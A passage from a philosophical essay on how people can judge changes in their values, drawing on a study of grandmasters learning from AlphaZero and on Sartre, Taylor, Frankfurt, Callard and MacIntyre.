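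- *Novelty.* They checked whether positions from AlphaZero's games accounted for the concept better than positions from human games did. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one position, most players would press on with an attack against a weakened king, but AlphaZero pulled its queen back and began moving its pieces to the other side of the board. Another puzzle led to a plan in which White gave up the queen for two less valuable pieces. One grandmaster described an idea in the study as useful but "not natural".

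Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All of them improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The study had no comparison group, so some of the puzzles in the last round may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard, since chess programs have long been much stronger than people, but Schut and colleagues didn't test whether the champions went on to win more games.

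It still makes sense to say that the champions found *better* moves, because they already wanted to win and didn't need to adopt a new goal. Even here, though, "better" can refer to different aims. AlphaZero learned to find the best move against the strongest replies, while a human player may do better with a weaker move that confuses a tired opponent.

Similarly, a foreign mind could presumably teach us about living when we already have the aim it helps us pursue. If visitors showed Marta how to catch more fish with less fuel, she could see for herself that it worked, however odd their method looked. But if they recommended a whole way of life that seemed as unnatural as AlphaZero's queen retreat, nobody could test it the way we test a chess move, by playing out the game, because people disagree about what would count as winning.

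### By what standard?

A chess champion may also wonder whether she should have given her life to chess. Suppose that at seventeen she could have become a doctor instead. If she had asked which career would help more people, she would have been using a standard that came from something she already cared about. She could then have asked whether helping people should matter so much to her, but she would have needed another standard to answer that, and she could have questioned that standard too. To choose at all, she would have had to stop asking at some point and rely on a standard she hadn't justified.

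Sartre accepts that the questions end in a choice that no standard supports. Charles Taylor, who objected that Sartre's student was torn between claims he hadn't created, asks in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) what such a choice could be like. If the girl weighs the good a doctor does against the beauty of chess, she is using standards she did not choose. If she has no standards, she can only find herself leaning one way, as she might towards one cake in a bakery window. Taylor doubts that this is a choice between ways of life. He thinks we can choose between values that already have a claim on us, but can't choose all our values from nothing.

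Taylor seems right about choosing all our values at once. But a person's existing standards may not settle what she should do. Jon's values might rule out the trawler but leave open whether his weight on the catch should be 0.3 or 0.5, and that choice would decide between D and B. If he has thought about it as carefully as he can, he may simply have to pick.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks the questions stop when we reach something we can't help caring about. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he argues that nobody can work out how to live before caring about anything, because they would first need to know what counts in favour of one life over another. He thinks his children are so valuable to him because he loves them, not that he loves them because he noticed their value. In another example, a mother decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child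 for adoption, but then finds she can't. Unlike an addict who wishes he could quit, she doesn't want to become someone who could give up her child.

This explains why people rarely feel they need to justify caring about their children. It also makes their deepest concerns less arbitrary than a choice between cakes. But it doesn't show that those concerns are good. A father who can't help caring about his family's honour may feel compelled to kill a daughter who has damaged it. Frankfurt could point out that the father probably loves his daughter too, but if the father doesn't, Frankfurt has no more to appeal to than Street does when she considers Caligula.

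### Learning to value something

People also come to care about things they were once indifferent to. The American philosopher Agnes Callard examines how they do this in *Aspiration* (2018). Suppose a student takes a music class because she wants to love classical music. She finds symphonies dull, and may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake until the end. But she thinks there is something in the music that she can't yet hear, so when she gets bored, she blames herself, not the composer.

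Callard calls the student's reason for listening *proleptic*, or anticipatory, because it depends partly on what she cares about now and partly on a value she expects to understand better later. Paul's would-be vampire has to decide all at once whether to become someone with new values, but Callard thinks people usually acquire new values gradually and can learn from teachers and correct their mistakes as they go.

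If Callard is right, the student can start with only a vague idea of what is good about music and improve it by listening. Many people seem to come to love chess, gardening or a religion this way. But someone who joins a destructive cult could describe herself in the same way. At first the sermons bore her, and she takes this as a sign of her own shallowness. After a year of effort she finds them profound. Callard's account helps explain how both women could change for reasons, but we still need a way to tell whether either has changed for the better.

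### When a new outlook explains why the old one failed

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre proposes a way to judge such changes in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* (1977), and applies it to moral traditions in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). Taylor defends a similar idea in *Explanation and Practical Reason*. Both look at what happens when someone moves from one outlook to another, rather than testing each against a neutral standard. The new outlook is better if, by the old one's own standards, it solves problems that the old one could not, and if it explains why the old one could not solve them.

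Physics provides an example. Followers of Aristotle thought that a cannonball keeps moving only while something pushes it, so they struggled to explain why it flies on after leaving the cannon. Some suggested that air rushes round behind it and pushes it, but even people who shared their assumptions found this hard to believe. Later physicists said that a moving body carries on until something slows it down, so nothing needs to push the cannonball through the air. They could also explain why Aristotle's view had seemed so natural, since friction soon stops most things that people push.

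Taylor thinks people make similar progress in understanding their own lives. In one of his examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and assumes nobody can do both. When he realises he can, he sees how much he loves her. His new view is better than his old one because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. He doesn't need a general theory of love to know this.

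The proposal can also work for a whole way of life. Suppose a village judges its success by the size of its catch, and buys larger boats every year while the catch keeps shrinking. A new generation limits the fishing season, and the catch recovers. The young can explain that the catch shrank because their parents took fish before the fish had time to breed. The new way of fishing is better by the parents' own standard, even if nobody claims that it is better in an absolute sense or the best possible.

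The proposal is harder to apply to two outlooks that each claim to have overcome the other. Daniel grew up in a church and left it. He had believed that a loving God watches over every child, and he couldn't reconcile this with the death of his baby nephew. He thought none of the answers he heard met the standards of honesty and compassion that the church had taught him. He now thinks that nobody intended the death, and that people believe otherwise because it comforts them. His sister-in-law Ruth grew up without religion and joined the same church. She had believed that friends, interesting work and pleasure would be enough for a good life, but when she had all three, her life felt pointless. She now thinks that God made her for something greater, and that she had been too proud to see this.

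MacIntyre would tell each of them to consider the other's outlook at its best. Daniel should read theologians who have thought hard about suffering, and Ruth should read atheists who have thought hard about what makes a life meaningful. Neither could then win just by refuting a weak version of the other's view. MacIntyre became a Catholic and argued that the tradition of Thomas Aquinas had succeeded where its rivals had failed.

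But suppose Daniel and Ruth do the reading and neither changes their mind. Each has solved one problem and taken on the other's. Leaving the church will look like progress to Daniel if he thinks the suffering of children is by far the more serious problem, and joining it will look like progress to Ruth if she thinks the same about a pointless life. They have to decide how much weight to give each problem, just as Marta and Jon did with the catch. Their explanations of each other's mistakes don't help much either. Daniel says Ruth wanted comfort, and Ruth says Daniel was too proud to accept what he couldn't understand. An Aristotelian could test what the new physicists said about friction by rolling a ball over smooth and rough ground, but Daniel and Ruth have no test they would both accept.

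The proposal can also miss an improvement. Hopster discusses a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old racism. On Hopster's view, the man was mistaken at the time only if something he already valued, together with the facts, gave him a reason to reject that racism. Perhaps he hated cowards and came to see that attacking people at night in a mask was cowardly. In that case his new outlook solves a problem he already had. But suppose his racism had been consistent and faded after a blow to the head. By his old standards he would have gained nothing, yet most people would say he had changed for the better.

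A long series of improvements could raise the opposite problem. Suppose a woman changes into a very different kind of mind over a thousand small steps, each of which solves a problem she could recognise just before taking it. She begins by getting rid of her headaches and ends up wanting nothing but the patterns of light that Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self admired. Every step might pass MacIntyre's test, but her standards also change a little each time, so her original self might be horrified by the result.
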